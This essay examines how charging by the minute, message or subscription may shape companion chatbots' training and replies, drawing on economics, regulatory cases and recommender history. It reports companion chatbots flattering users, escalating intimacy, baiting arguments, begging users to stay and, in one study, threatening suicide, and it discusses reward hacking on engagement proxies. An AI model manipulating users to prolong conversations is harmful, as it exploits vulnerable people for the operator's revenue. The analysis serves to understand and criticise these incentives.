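# How Charging by the Minute or the Message Shapes What Chatbots Learn

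## What do chatbot companies charge for, and how do their models learn from users?

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then adjust until the output reads as helpful or friendly talk. Companies sell chatbots as work assistants, customer-service agents and companion apps, which centre on a lasting relationship with a character rather than on tasks. Some of these companies earn more the longer a user talks. The worry is that this pushes their chatbots toward flattery and rising emotional intensity, and leaves some users unable to cut back.

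Just Like Me, a company in Southern California, charges $1.99 a minute for video calls with an AI-generated Jesus, according to an April 2026 Associated Press story carried by KSL, *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*. The avatar offers prayer and encouragement and can refer to earlier calls. "You do feel a little accountable to the AI," the chief executive, Chris Breed, told the agency, adding, "You've made an attachment."

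At that rate, a twenty-minute call costs twice as much as a ten-minute one. For the price to shape the avatar's replies, the company has to track a number that moves with its income, such as minutes per caller, and use it to train its model or choose between versions. That process has to make some replies more common than others, and those replies have to affect the people who hear them. For Just Like Me, only the price is on record. Breed said that the company trained its model on the King James Bible and on sermons, which leaves open whether call length ever played a part.

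### Ways of charging

Charging by the minute is the most direct form of time-based revenue, meaning income that rises with the length of a conversation. CarynAI, a voice companion modelled on a social-media influencer, was already charging a dollar a minute in 2023. Just Like Me sells minutes in bundles, including one of 45 minutes a month for $49.99, or $1.11 a minute. ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat 'Jesus AI' Like the Real Jesus?* describes a test call in April 2026 that cost $24.75 for 24 minutes, on top of a subscription that would renew at $39.95 a month after the free trial.

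Other companies sell credits and deduct them as the user talks. In June 2026, Affiny, a companion app without a subscription, listed rates of one coin for a text message in its fast mode, three coins for a message with a longer, richer answer, and thirty coins for a minute of live voice. New users receive 200 coins, enough for 200 fast messages or just under seven minutes of live voice.

Other companies offer a free tier with a cap. Seewa AI, a companion site that one developer runs from a flat in Paris, gave non-paying users ten messages a day and sold plans at $12.49 and $24.99 a month when reporters visited for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026). Users reach the limit in the middle of a conversation, so they buy a plan to keep talking.

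When subscribers pay a flat rate, the company earns nothing extra if they talk more, and its income depends on whether they renew. Character.AI, where people talk to characters written by other users, has a free tier and a paid tier, which *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) still listed at $9.99 a month in September 2026. Much of what subscribers pay for is avoiding inconveniences. eesel AI's *Character AI pricing in 2026* lists advertisements in the middle of chats, slow service at peak hours, limits on the length of voice calls and a daily cap on asking for a different reply. Replika, an older companion app, sells closeness more openly. *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* (Ruchica S, 2026) notes that Replika's documentation offers buyers of the Ultra plan "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection". The app's paid features also include the companion's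 relationship status.

Advertising ties a company's income to use without charging the user, and the placement of the advertisements determines which kind of use earns money. In November 2025, HiWaifu, an app with anime characters, played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, *Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). The company earns more from this placement when users open chats more often, but not when they stay longer. Advertisements inside the conversation also earn more as chats get longer, and a small industry now supplies them. Rijo mentions Kontext, which raised $10 million for the purpose in April 2025, and Taboola, which opened its own system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026.

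Companies that sell chatbots to other businesses also charge by time, but the business pays instead of the person talking to the bot. In its guide *Voice AI pricing in 2026*, Ringly.io, which makes phone agents for online shops, advertised a plan of $349 a month for 1,000 minutes and $0.19 for each extra minute. A shop on this plan has reason to want short calls. Some customer-service vendors instead charge the business per result, such as each query the bot settles without a human.

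### How much of the market runs on a meter

There appears to be no published count of companion apps by whether they charge for each minute or message, and the closest surveys describe a mix of subscriptions and in-app currencies. Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most widely used companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi), paid for features in each, and found that all five combined the two. The currency bought anything from items for the character to more or better AI-generated content, so it was only partly a charge for conversation. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) scanned 110 platforms using data from early 2025 and described much the same pattern, with in-app currencies alongside premium subscriptions that unlock explicit content and unlimited interaction. Consumer AI as a whole looks similar. PitchBook's *The State of Consumer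 AI* (2026) sorted companies by monthly price in March and interpreted the cluster of cheap plans as a sign that converting free users to paying ones was still the default.

The question of whether charging by the minute or message trains a chatbot to prolong conversations therefore concerns a small, uncounted part of the market, which includes Just Like Me and Affiny. Most companion apps seem to make their money from subscriptions sold to users who reach a cap or paywall, as well as from credits and advertisements. Conversation still contributes to income in those apps, but the link is weaker and varies by product.

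A good deal of companionship also happens outside companion apps. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that ChatGPT accounted for 36.7 percent of the companions, Character.AI for 2.6 percent, and Replika for 1.6 percent. One forum is a poor sample of all users, but these figures are a reason not to assume that people form attachments mainly to products sold for companionship, or only under per-minute pricing.

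The most specific revenue figures come from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores. It counted 337 companion apps with revenue in mid-2025. According to Rijo's report of the data, users had spent $221 million on these apps by July 2025, including $82 million in the first half of that year. The top tenth of apps earned 89 percent of the revenue. Rijo also reports that users spent $162.8 million on romantic and adult apps alone in the first half of 2026, but doesn't name the firm that produced this figure. For comparison, Sensor Tower (2026), another analytics firm, expected in-app revenue from all AI apps to pass $4 billion in the same six months.

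Other estimates are much larger. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the UK companion sector's revenue at about £1.3 billion for 2024, a figure that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism repeated. That is several times what Appfigures recorded up to mid-2025, so the two figures almost certainly cover different things. Estimates are difficult partly because it is unclear how to count general assistants. Qian and colleagues estimated that companion-like use of products such as ChatGPT brought in between $164 million and $1.8 billion a year, and they could find revenue data for only 4.2 percent of the companies that make romantic companions. The app-store figures are safer to reason from, though they leave out what users pay on the web.

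Well under 5 percent of companion app users subscribe, according to a study of 4,346 apps by Deepsee.io, a company that vets advertising space, which PPC Land reported in July 2026. Store listings do not show who subscribes, so the figure looks more like an industry estimate than a count. If it is roughly right, more than 95 percent of users bring in money only if they watch advertisements, buy occasional credits or subscribe later.

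### What small developers told reporters

The Bureau's reporters interviewed four people who had built companion or roleplay sites. One of them, Noé Campo, launched Seewa AI in March 2026 after three weeks of work. When he was interviewed, the site had nearly 400 users, around 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in recurring revenue. At Campo's prices, that revenue could come from at most eight subscribers, or 2 percent of users, which fits the Deepsee.io estimate. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo said. He had also built a system that emails users who have not replied for several days and refers to their last conversation. His example was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

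Dennis Colley did the opposite at HereHaven. Free users can send unlimited messages, and paying users get longer responses, more personas and several chats at once with the same character. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter and has since sold it, said the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site and the top 1 percent spent three to four hours. Luong said the aim in the business was to "just maximise engagement". Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania, said anyone who looks only for money will drop all guardrails, and also that stricter age checks would drive users away.

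These are candid statements about motive from people with little reason to invent them, but they are weaker evidence about what the models learned. Campo's email came from a rule that Campo wrote, and 5,000 messages would be very little data for training a model. OpenCharacter let users plug in AI models of their choice, which other developers had trained without Luong's involvement. The usage times are Luong's own figures. The interviews do document a shorter feedback loop that needs no machine learning. Campo and Luong both read their users' private chats, saw what held people's interest, and could change the product the same afternoon.

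### How a company changes a chatbot already in use

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely each possible next word is. A company that wants different replies can change the weights, or change only other parts of the chatbot.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. If a company fine-tunes on ten thousand conversations that users rated highly, the model will produce more replies of that kind. The examples show the model what to imitate, but not how a good reply differs from a slightly better one.

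For that, companies use a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for a reply, such as the chance that the user answers it or likes it. The training data can come straight from the product's logs: each past reply, paired with a record of what the user did next. In reinforcement learning the chatbot then writes large numbers of replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In its usual form the training looks for the model π that maximises

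E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and r is the reward model's score, so the first term is the average score of π's replies. The second term measures how far π has drifted from π₀, the model at the start of this training. The factor β sets how strongly drift is penalized, so a lower β lets the chatbot move further from π₀ to get a better score.

The score is a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that the company uses in place of what it cares about. A person may reply to a message because it helped or because it provoked them, and a reward model trained only on whether people replied will score both kinds of message alike. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward without producing what the designers wanted the reward to represent.

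Best-of-N selection uses a reward model to choose replies without changing the chatbot's weights. The system drafts N replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose one draft in ten ends with a plea to stay a little longer, and the reward model always scores such drafts above the others. With a single draft, users see the plea 10 percent of the time. With four drafts, they see it whenever at least one contains it, which happens in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, of cases. With sixteen drafts, the figure is 81 percent, even though the chance that any given draft contains the plea is still 10 percent.

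An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Companies commonly compare engagement, meaning measured use such as minutes, messages or sessions. They may also compare mean conversation length, the average number of user messages in a session, or retention, the share of users who are still active a given number of days after they started. The company then keeps the version with the better results. The two versions may be differently trained models or two wordings of the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. An operator can take under a minute to add an instruction telling a character to end every reply with a question, then learn from an A/B test within days whether people talk for longer.

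Many companion companies reserve the right to train on what users write. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, identified 489 companion apps, sampled 30 and found privacy policies for 27 of them. Nine policies explicitly allowed the company to train AI models on user content. Fourteen used vaguer language, such as "improving our services". Only the policies for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users opt out of training and keep using the service. A policy can permit training, but outsiders mostly cannot see whether a company trains its models or which signal it uses.

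### Where revenue can enter

Revenue can influence any of these procedures. A company can pick fine-tuning examples from the chats of people who went on to subscribe. It can train the reward model to predict whether the user will buy credits, or a proxy such as whether they will send another message. It can decide A/B tests by revenue per user. Staff can reverse a prompt change if revenue falls after it. If longer chats bring in more money and a team reports minutes of use every week, changes that increase those minutes will tend to be kept, even if no one has written an instruction to keep people talking. These are all forms of selection pressure, which is any process that makes some kinds of reply more common because they score better on a metric, whether or not anyone intends it.

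Not every company can use every route. Matthew Sanders, the founder of the religious-technology firm Longbeard, described "AI wrappers" to the Associated Press in the story that KSL carried. These products put an interface for religious users on top of an existing model. The operator of a wrapper often can't access the model's weights, but can still change the prompts, characters and tests, and choose which supplier's model to rent.

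Characters also compete with one another. Rauh and colleagues recorded that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot display how much use each character gets and pay users in the app's currency for making popular ones. Nine of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues sampled had leaderboards of characters or their creators. Qian and colleagues report that some platforms pay creators according to measures such as the number of messages. Suppose one character on such a platform lets people leave and another begs them to stay. If the second gets more messages, it will rise in the rankings and earn its creator more, and other creators will copy it. Users will then encounter more begging over time, even though no one has retrained a model.

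The market sorts apps in a similar way. Appfigures found that a tenth of the apps take 89 percent of the revenue, so most people who use a companion app use one of the commercial winners, and newcomers can copy those winners. The winners may not have succeeded because of their chatbots' replies, since marketing, an early start or a better underlying model would produce the same concentration.

### Flattery, escalation and dependence

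Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can occur in a single reply, so a researcher can test for it by stating a wrong opinion and checking whether the chatbot endorses it. A coding assistant with little personality can be sycophantic.

Escalation is a rise in the emotional, romantic, sexual or delusional intensity of a conversation. Detecting it requires the whole transcript and some idea of how intense the conversation was at the start, because companion apps often start at a high intensity. Rauh and colleagues noticed characters professing a connection with the user very soon after first contact. A character that declares love in its first message and stays equally intense is not escalating. Some escalation comes from the product rather than the model. Linky, Paradot and Replika track the user's relationship with a character in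 levels, and reaching a new level unlocks features such as greater "intimacy".

Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other relationships, despite a wish to cut back or evident harm. It describes the person, so neither a transcript nor a usage log can establish it. Someone who spends three hours a day on OpenCharacter may be dependent on it or may have an absorbing hobby, and finding out which requires asking about the rest of that person's life.

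Flattering users and keeping them talking are different outcomes, though they often occur together. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions raised the emotional intensity of the relationship, adapted closely to the user's point of view, asked to be cared for and coaxed users to keep talking. Some also baited users into arguments, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Arguments and threats like these can prolong a conversation without flattering the user. The participants were recruited from Reddit, RedNote, Discord and people who had already posted publicly about their companions, so the study shows that these behaviours occur but not how often. The *International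 AI Safety Report 2025* likewise lists emotional dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs as distinct risks of companion apps.

Distinguishing these outcomes matters for the argument about prices, because different signals may favour different behaviour. A reward model trained on likes could easily learn to favour flattery, since people tend to like being agreed with. One trained on whether the user sends another message could just as easily favour cliffhangers, confessions or fights.

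## When does a company gain by prolonging a paid conversation?

A fight or a cliffhanger may keep a user typing tonight but make them less likely to come back next month. The company also pays for the computing needed to produce each extra reply. So a longer conversation isn't necessarily more profitable, even when the company charges by the minute.

### A model of profit per user

What a user is worth to a company is roughly the monthly margin times the number of months the user can be expected to stay:

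profit per user = m / (1 − r)

Here m is the company's monthly earnings from the user after computing costs, and r is monthly retention, the share of customers who stay from one month to the next. If r is 90 percent, a tenth of the customers leave each month and the average customer stays for 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 months. The formula assumes that the chance of leaving is the same every month and ignores the cost of finding new users.

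Suppose a company can choose between two conversational styles. The numbers that follow are invented. In style A, the chatbot answers people and lets them go. They talk for 120 minutes a month, and retention is 90 percent. In style B, the chatbot uses hooks and quarrels to keep them talking. They talk for 192 minutes a month, but some tire of it and retention is 85 percent. Computing costs 2 cents a minute in both.

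If the company charges 10 cents a minute, it keeps 8 cents after computing costs. It makes $9.60 a month for ten months from a style A user, or $96, and $15.36 a month for 6.7 months from a style B user, or $102.40, so it does better with B. If it charges a flat $15 a month instead, a style A user costs $2.40 a month in computing, and the company keeps $12.60 a month, or $126 in all. It keeps $11.16 a month from a style B user, or $74.40 in all, so it does much better with A.

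| Profit per user (invented numbers) | Style A, 90% retention | Style B, 85% retention | Style B, 84% retention | Style B, 92% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents a minute | $96.00 | $102.40 | $96.00 | $192.00 |
| Flat $15 a month | $126.00 | $74.40 | $69.75 | $139.50 |

A small drop in retention would erase the per-minute seller's advantage from B. The seller earns 8 cents on every minute, so its earnings from a user depend on the total number of minutes the user buys before leaving, which is 1,200 under A and 1,280 under B. B users talk 60 percent more each month, but their monthly rate of leaving is 50 percent higher (15 percent instead of 10). If retention under B fell by one more point, to 84 percent, the rate of leaving would also be 60 percent higher and the two styles would earn the same. The loss of users can therefore deter a company that charges by time from choosing B.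 The price doesn't affect this comparison as long as it exceeds the cost of computing and users behave the same way, so a company charging $1.99 a minute, as Just Like Me does, would rank the two styles in the same order.

That discipline works only if the company waits long enough to see the loss. If retention under B were 80 percent, a B user would be worth $76.80 to the per-minute seller, compared with $96 for an A user. Yet after twelve months the average B user would have brought in $71.52 and the average A user $68.89, and A would not pull ahead until the fourteenth month. A company that chose between the styles with a two-week A/B test would pick B and earn less in the long run.

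The flat-fee seller earns nothing from the extra minutes, which cost it $1.44 per user each month, but it gains from anything that keeps people subscribed. Suppose style B creates attachment and retention rises to 92 percent. Each user of style B is then worth $139.50 under the flat fee, compared with $126 for style A. B breaks even with A under the flat fee when B's retention is about 91.1 percent. Between 84 and 91.1 percent, the two ways of charging favour different styles, and above that range both favour B. A rise in retention is plausible, since the companion app Chai has reported that retention rises along with conversation length.

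Retention of 92 percent could also mean that people like the product. Someone who wants to cancel but can't bring themselves to do it contributes as much to r as a satisfied customer, and you can't tell from the company's accounts which customers are which.

Retention also depends on what competitors offer. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) constructs an example in which a person stops using an app once their interest drops below a threshold. When competing apps start to serve more addictive content, the app's most profitable policy also becomes more addictive, and the person uses it more. In a market like that, the threat of losing users pushes a company toward style B.

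### Customers who cannot tell how much they need

The profit model assumes that a company can lengthen conversations without users objecting. Users might not object if they can't tell how much service they need. Economists call such services credence goods. The seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge the service even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, distinguish overtreatment (providing more than the customer needs) from undertreatment (providing too little) and overcharging (billing for service the seller never provided). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations.

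Stretching a conversation past the point where it helps would be overtreatment. The theory fits best where people come for advice or reassurance. Someone who calls an AI Jesus about a failing marriage can't easily tell whether the problem needed ten minutes or forty. The theory fits roleplay less well, because people can best judge for themselves whether they are still entertained. It is also unclear how much more the seller knows than the customer. A mechanic has looked inside the car, whereas a chatbot company can learn from its logs which replies keep people talking, but not how much talk any one person needs.

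### Customers who misjudge their own future use

People can also understand a service well and still misjudge how much they will use it. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) worked out which contracts a profit-maximising firm would offer such customers. The customers in their model have time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that they plan to be patient next month but choose what is pleasant when the month arrives. They are also partly naive, meaning that they underestimate this tendency in themselves.

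The best contract for a firm depends on whether its product's benefits come before or after its drawbacks. A leisure good, such as credit-card spending, gives its benefit immediately and has its drawbacks later. Customers underestimate how much they will consume, so a high price per unit does little to deter them from signing up, and the firm sets that price above its own cost. Gym visits require effort first and bring benefits later. Customers overestimate how often they will go, so the firm does better by charging a membership fee and making each visit cheap or free.

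Companion chat looks like a leisure good, because the comfort is immediate and the lost sleep or money comes later. A user who expects to talk for an hour a month at 10 cents a minute plans to spend $6, and pays $12 if they talk for two hours. But the theory covers only how a firm prices a fixed product. The firm profits from a weakness its customers already have and never makes it worse, whereas a chatbot company can also change the replies. In the theory, customers also sign a contract in advance, which fits someone who buys a monthly bundle better than someone who buys a few coins at a time.

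*Overestimating Self-Control* (2004), by the same economists, examined records of 7,978 members of three US health clubs. It found evidence that members who paid a flat fee overestimated how often they would attend and were slow to cancel. For a chatbot company that charges a flat fee, the most profitable subscriber in any month is one who pays and never opens the app, since the whole $15 is margin. Some subscribers may therefore stay without being attached to the chatbot or satisfied with it, and the company can earn from them without holding their attention.

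Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, added habit formation. The customer can buy one unit in each of two periods, and buying the first makes them want the second more. The firm sets all prices at the outset. If the customer foresees the habit, the firm prices each unit at cost and takes its profit through a fixed fee. If they don't, the firm's best contract is what Triviza calls "bargain then rip-off", with a fixed fee, a first unit priced below cost and a second priced above it. The firm can exploit customers for whom the damage from addiction outweighs the extra enjoyment. Customers who mostly acquire a taste for the product get more out of the contract than they expected.

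Some chatbot prices partly follow this pattern. Affiny, for example, gives new users free coins, though free samples make sense for any unfamiliar product. Ringly.io, which sells to businesses, does the reverse. Its plan works out to about 35 cents a minute for the first 1,000 minutes and 19 cents a minute after that, which is closer to the contract Triviza derives for buyers who can forecast their own use.

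### Companies that earn from attention

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a platform that degrades its service to make it last longer, unlike the sellers in these theories of pricing. The platform earns from the user's attention, knows the user's preferences perfectly and controls everything the user learns. The user is fully rational, wants information to make a decision, is made worse off by waiting and can stop at any time. Under these assumptions, the user spends a good deal of time on the platform and ends up no better off than if they had decided at once without it.

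In their worked example the user must pick one of two options and has no idea which is right. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and waiting costs 2 per unit of time. The platform sends a tip at an unpredictable moment. Because people can absorb only so much information at once, a more accurate tip takes longer to arrive on average. The user would prefer a tip that is right 73 percent of the time, which takes 0.111 units of time. The expected payoff is

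0.462 − 2 × 0.111 = 0.24

The platform can instead offer a tip that is right 92 percent of the time and takes 0.404 units:

0.832 − 2 × 0.404 = 0.02

The user now waits 3.6 times as long and gains almost nothing. They stay because waiting is worth 0.02 on average, while a guess is worth zero. Until a tip arrives, they are in the same position as at the start, so waiting remains the better choice. The platform can make the tips even rarer and more accurate, until the gain from waiting is zero.

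A chatbot that hinted at an important insight and held it back would be doing something similar. The theory would not require that chatbot's users to be lonely or weak-willed, so it usefully balances accounts that attribute all the harm to users' vulnerability. But it assumes more control than chatbot companies have, since users can interrupt, ask a direct question, or ask a different chatbot. Hébert and Zhong give an example in which a platform with a narrower choice of signals has to leave the user with some benefit. They also show that the interests of platform and user can coincide completely if beliefs can change only gradually. Many users of companion chatbots also talk because they enjoy it, not because they are trying to decide something.

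The platform in this model earns money from advertising, so its users spend time but no money. If it charged 10 cents a minute, waiting would also cost them money, and a rational user would leave sooner. A visible per-minute charge therefore limits how long a company can stall, a limit that a company funded by ads inside the chat doesn't face.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that choose how addictive to make their services. The paper defines a more addictive service as one that gives people less benefit from joining but makes each additional minute more valuable. People see how addictive each service is, decide which ones to join, and then divide their time among them. A company's revenue rises with the time people spend on its service.

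In one of their examples, someone who spends an amount of attention a on a service with addictiveness d gains 1 − e^−(a−d) from the service and loses 0.5a by spending that attention. If d is zero, they spend 0.69 units and have a net gain of 0.15. A monopolist that earns from attention, and whose user has plenty of time, raises d to 0.31. The user then spends a full unit and has no net gain, but still joins because staying away would be no better.

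Competition helps when people have time to spare, because a rival gives them somewhere else to go and companies have to offer something better. When people's time is already full, a company can grow only by taking minutes from its rivals, which it does by making its service more addictive. A limit on use helps under both monopoly and competition, but it solves the problem only under monopoly. If the law capped use at the time people would spend on a harmless version, a monopolist would have no reason to make its service addictive, but competing companies would still fight over the remaining minutes. People can't get the same result by setting their own limits, because one person's limit doesn't change what companies build.

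Ichihashi and Kim also considered companies that charge a price for joining and earn nothing from attention. These companies choose zero addictiveness. This is the clearest theoretical argument for a flat fee, but users aren't necessarily better off under one. In the example above, a monopolist could charge 0.15 for the harmless version and again leave the user with no net benefit. When two or more companies divide a fixed amount of attention, users are strictly better off if the companies earn from attention than if they charge for joining. Each company has to leave its users at least as well off as they would be if they dropped it and spent the time on its rivals. Addictive rivals make that extra time more valuable, so each company has to offer more.

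This model fits chatbots poorly in two ways. People in it recognise an addictive service before they join, and someone installing a companion app for the first time probably can't. They also join only once, whereas a real subscription renews every month and attachment can affect whether the user keeps it. That is how the flat-fee seller in the profit model reached $139.50. Ichihashi and Kim's result that flat fees remove the motive for addictiveness depends on leaving out renewal. They also leave out prices that vary with attention, so their theory does not directly cover a company such as Just Like Me, whose users pay for each minute themselves.

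### Athens taxi drivers

Balafoutas and colleagues tested the theory of credence goods on taxi drivers in Athens in July 2010. Three men in their late twenties went to the same taxi stand one or two minutes apart and asked for the same destination. The first only named the destination, in Greek. The second also asked, in Greek, whether the driver knew the place, and said he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Each carried a hidden satellite logger that recorded the route. Together they took 174 rides on 15 routes.

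The drivers gained from every unnecessary kilometre. Those who leased their taxis paid a fixed fee of about €35 a shift and kept all the fares. The daytime tariff was €0.66 a kilometre, but the meter switched to €0.1775 a minute when the taxi moved at less than 16 kilometres an hour. After fuel, drivers earned about €0.37 for each minute of a detour and about €0.16 for each minute in a traffic jam. They therefore earned mostly by distance, and gained more from a longer route than from a slower one.

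The average ride was 12.9 kilometres, including one kilometre of unnecessary detour. Passengers who said they didn't know the city got detours twice as long as other passengers did. Drivers applied a wrong tariff in 11 percent of rides, with rates of 19 percent for passengers who spoke English and 7 percent for those who spoke Greek. The journal version, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), puts the effect of not knowing the tariff at about 15 percentage points. The working paper had found that drivers cheated passengers who looked rich more than others, but the journal version did not.

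Three of the same economists ran a follow-up study of 400 rides. Drivers were much more likely to overcharge when they knew someone else was paying the fare, according to Riley's *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* (2017). The drivers evidently judged how likely the passenger was to notice or care.

These experiments are good evidence that sellers paid by the meter prolong the service when the customer can't tell. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the meter itself, because they varied the passengers but not the tariff, and nobody measured what the same drivers would have done for a flat fare. An Athens driver will also probably never see the passenger again, so retention in the profit model is close to zero whatever he does, and a detour loses him no future business. Even so, drivers added only 8 percent to the average journey. Conscience, habit or fear of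 a complaint seems to have held most of them back. Companies that run companion apps have more repeat business to lose, which should make them more careful.

Balafoutas (2013) summed up the lesson on Oxford University Press's blog by writing that "information is the key". Unlike the English-speaking passengers in Athens, a chatbot user with a visible meter knows the price, but can't tell whether a shorter conversation would have done as much good.

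### Psychic lines and the "call average"

Psychic telephone lines are a closer comparison, because they sold conversation itself. In February 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Access Resource Services and Psychic Readers Network. These two Florida companies ran the lines that a television psychic called Miss Cleo advertised. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2002), the FTC said they typically charged callers $4.99 a minute after a few free minutes. Calls could last up to an hour and cost up to $300.

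According to the FTC, the companies also paid their psychic readers by the minute and tracked each reader's "call average", the mean number of minutes the reader kept callers on the line. The computer sent incoming calls first to the readers with the highest averages. Readers with lower averages got fewer calls and sometimes a lower rate of pay. The companies often set a minimum average of twelve or fifteen minutes, and readers who fell below it could lose their place on the network.

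The FTC alleged that readers slowly repeated callers' details, drew out readings on purpose, gave vague answers and avoided ending the call. Many used up the free minutes by taking down the caller's name, birth date and address before the reading began. Some told callers that time on hold was free or that their free minutes had not run out. In the television advertisements, by contrast, Miss Cleo usually finished a reading in under four minutes.

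If the allegations are accurate, the case shows each step by which charging by the minute changed the conversations callers had. The companies earned money by the minute, so they tracked each reader's average call length and sent more callers to readers with high averages. Callers became more likely to reach someone who stalled, even if no individual reader changed. This is selection pressure without machine learning, and a chatbot company could create similar pressure by using mean conversation length as its metric. The FTC said the companies also gave readers scripts and written guidelines that made readings longer.

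Fox News' *Uncle Sam Takes On Miss Cleo* put the average charge at more than $60 and the number of callers at nearly six million. At $4.99 a minute, $60 buys about twelve minutes, which is in line with the minimums in the complaint. The Southeast Missourian's *Regulators take on hot line for deceptive tactics* (2002) reported the company's reply that it had received a "handful" of complaints among millions of satisfied callers. Some callers surely enjoyed a long talk, and no comparable flat-fee line exists to show how long they would have talked without a per-minute charge.

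The companies also worked to bring people back. A business that can do this has less reason to worry about annoying its customers. The FTC alleged that the companies paid readers a bonus for each new address, and that they or their telemarketers phoned some people several times a day to say there was an urgent message for them. Noé Campo's system emails lapsed users of Seewa AI for the same purpose, on a far smaller scale.

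Psychic readers were paid by the minute, so each had a personal reason to prolong a conversation. A language model isn't paid, so any pressure on it to do the same has to come from how the company trains, instructs or selects it.

The case never went to trial. In November 2002 the companies agreed to give up all pay-per-call business, forgive an estimated $500 million in customers' charges and pay $5 million, the FTC announced. They did not admit to breaking the law, according to Chief Marketer's *Miss Cleo to Forgive $500 Million in Settlement With FTC*. The complaint's six counts concerned false promises of free readings, false statements about cost, improper billing threats, unwanted calls and missing price disclosures. The complaint did not treat rewarding readers for long calls or drawing out a reading as an offence in itself.

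### The 900-number rule

Pay-per-call services in the United States used telephone numbers beginning with 900. Callers did not always know what a call would cost, so Congress passed a law in 1992 requiring the FTC to regulate the industry. The FTC's 900-Number Rule took effect on 1 November 1993, according to the agency's guide to it.

The rule requires advertisements to give the cost of a call. If a call could cost more than two dollars, it must open with a recorded message that states the price. The FTC still described these requirements as current in a 2025 filing. Callers pay nothing if they hang up within three seconds of the tone that ends the message, according to the text CustomsMobile last checked in July 2026. The underlying statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 5711*, also requires companies to stop charging by time as soon as the caller disconnects. It bars them from directing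 services at children under 12, except for genuine educational services. Separate Federal Communications Commission rules forbid telephone companies from cutting off a customer's line over unpaid 900 charges and require them to offer to block 900 numbers.

Most of these protections help people decide whether to start a call and limit the harm from an unwanted bill. None of them changes what the seller earns from each additional minute or caps the length of a call. The Miss Cleo companies had offered their services since at least 1997, more than three years after the rule took effect, and the FTC still alleged systematic stalling. It also accused them of breaking the rule's price disclosure requirements, so the case is little evidence of how callers fare when a company complies.

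The rule also covers very little of today's market for paid conversation. The FTC (1998) version applies to services that people reach through a 900 number or another prefix designated by the Federal Communications Commission. The FTC later asked for comments on extending it to other telephone numbers, according to an agency notice (FTC, 2023). A video call with an AI Jesus at $1.99 a minute uses no such prefix, so the rule does not require it to open with a price message or let the caller hang up without charge.

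## What happened when recommender systems were tuned for time spent?

The companies behind Miss Cleo sent callers to the psychic readers who kept people on the line longest. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a person sees next, select in a similar way from billions of items. YouTube and Facebook sell advertising, so their income tends to rise with use. They tuned their recommenders on clicks, viewing time and comments for years before chatbot companies had much to tune. Company posts, leaked documents and outside experiments have made much of the result public.

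### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, whether or not people went on to watch them. The company then began to favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the YouTube post that explained the change, alluded to the result of favouring clicks with a joke about cleavage in thumbnails. YouTube took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it also gave its partners more chances to earn revenue.

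When YouTube tuned its recommender for time spent, views fell by 20 percent at once, according to a 2021 post in which the company described how the system had developed. YouTube also conceded in the post that "not all watchtime is equal", and the post's author admitted to staying up late watching random videos. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. The ranking uses these predictions along with clicks and watch time. When Fortune (2019) asked about new metrics, YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time as a measure of success.

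Measuring watch time fixed the problem with measuring clicks, because people soon leave a video that doesn't match its thumbnail. But watch time still counts in full when someone watches a video at two in the morning and regrets it.

### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook tried to reduce passive viewing. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, its head of News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Fortune (2018) reported that time spent had fallen roughly 5 percent by the end of that month, too early to reflect the whole change, which Mosseri expected to take several months.

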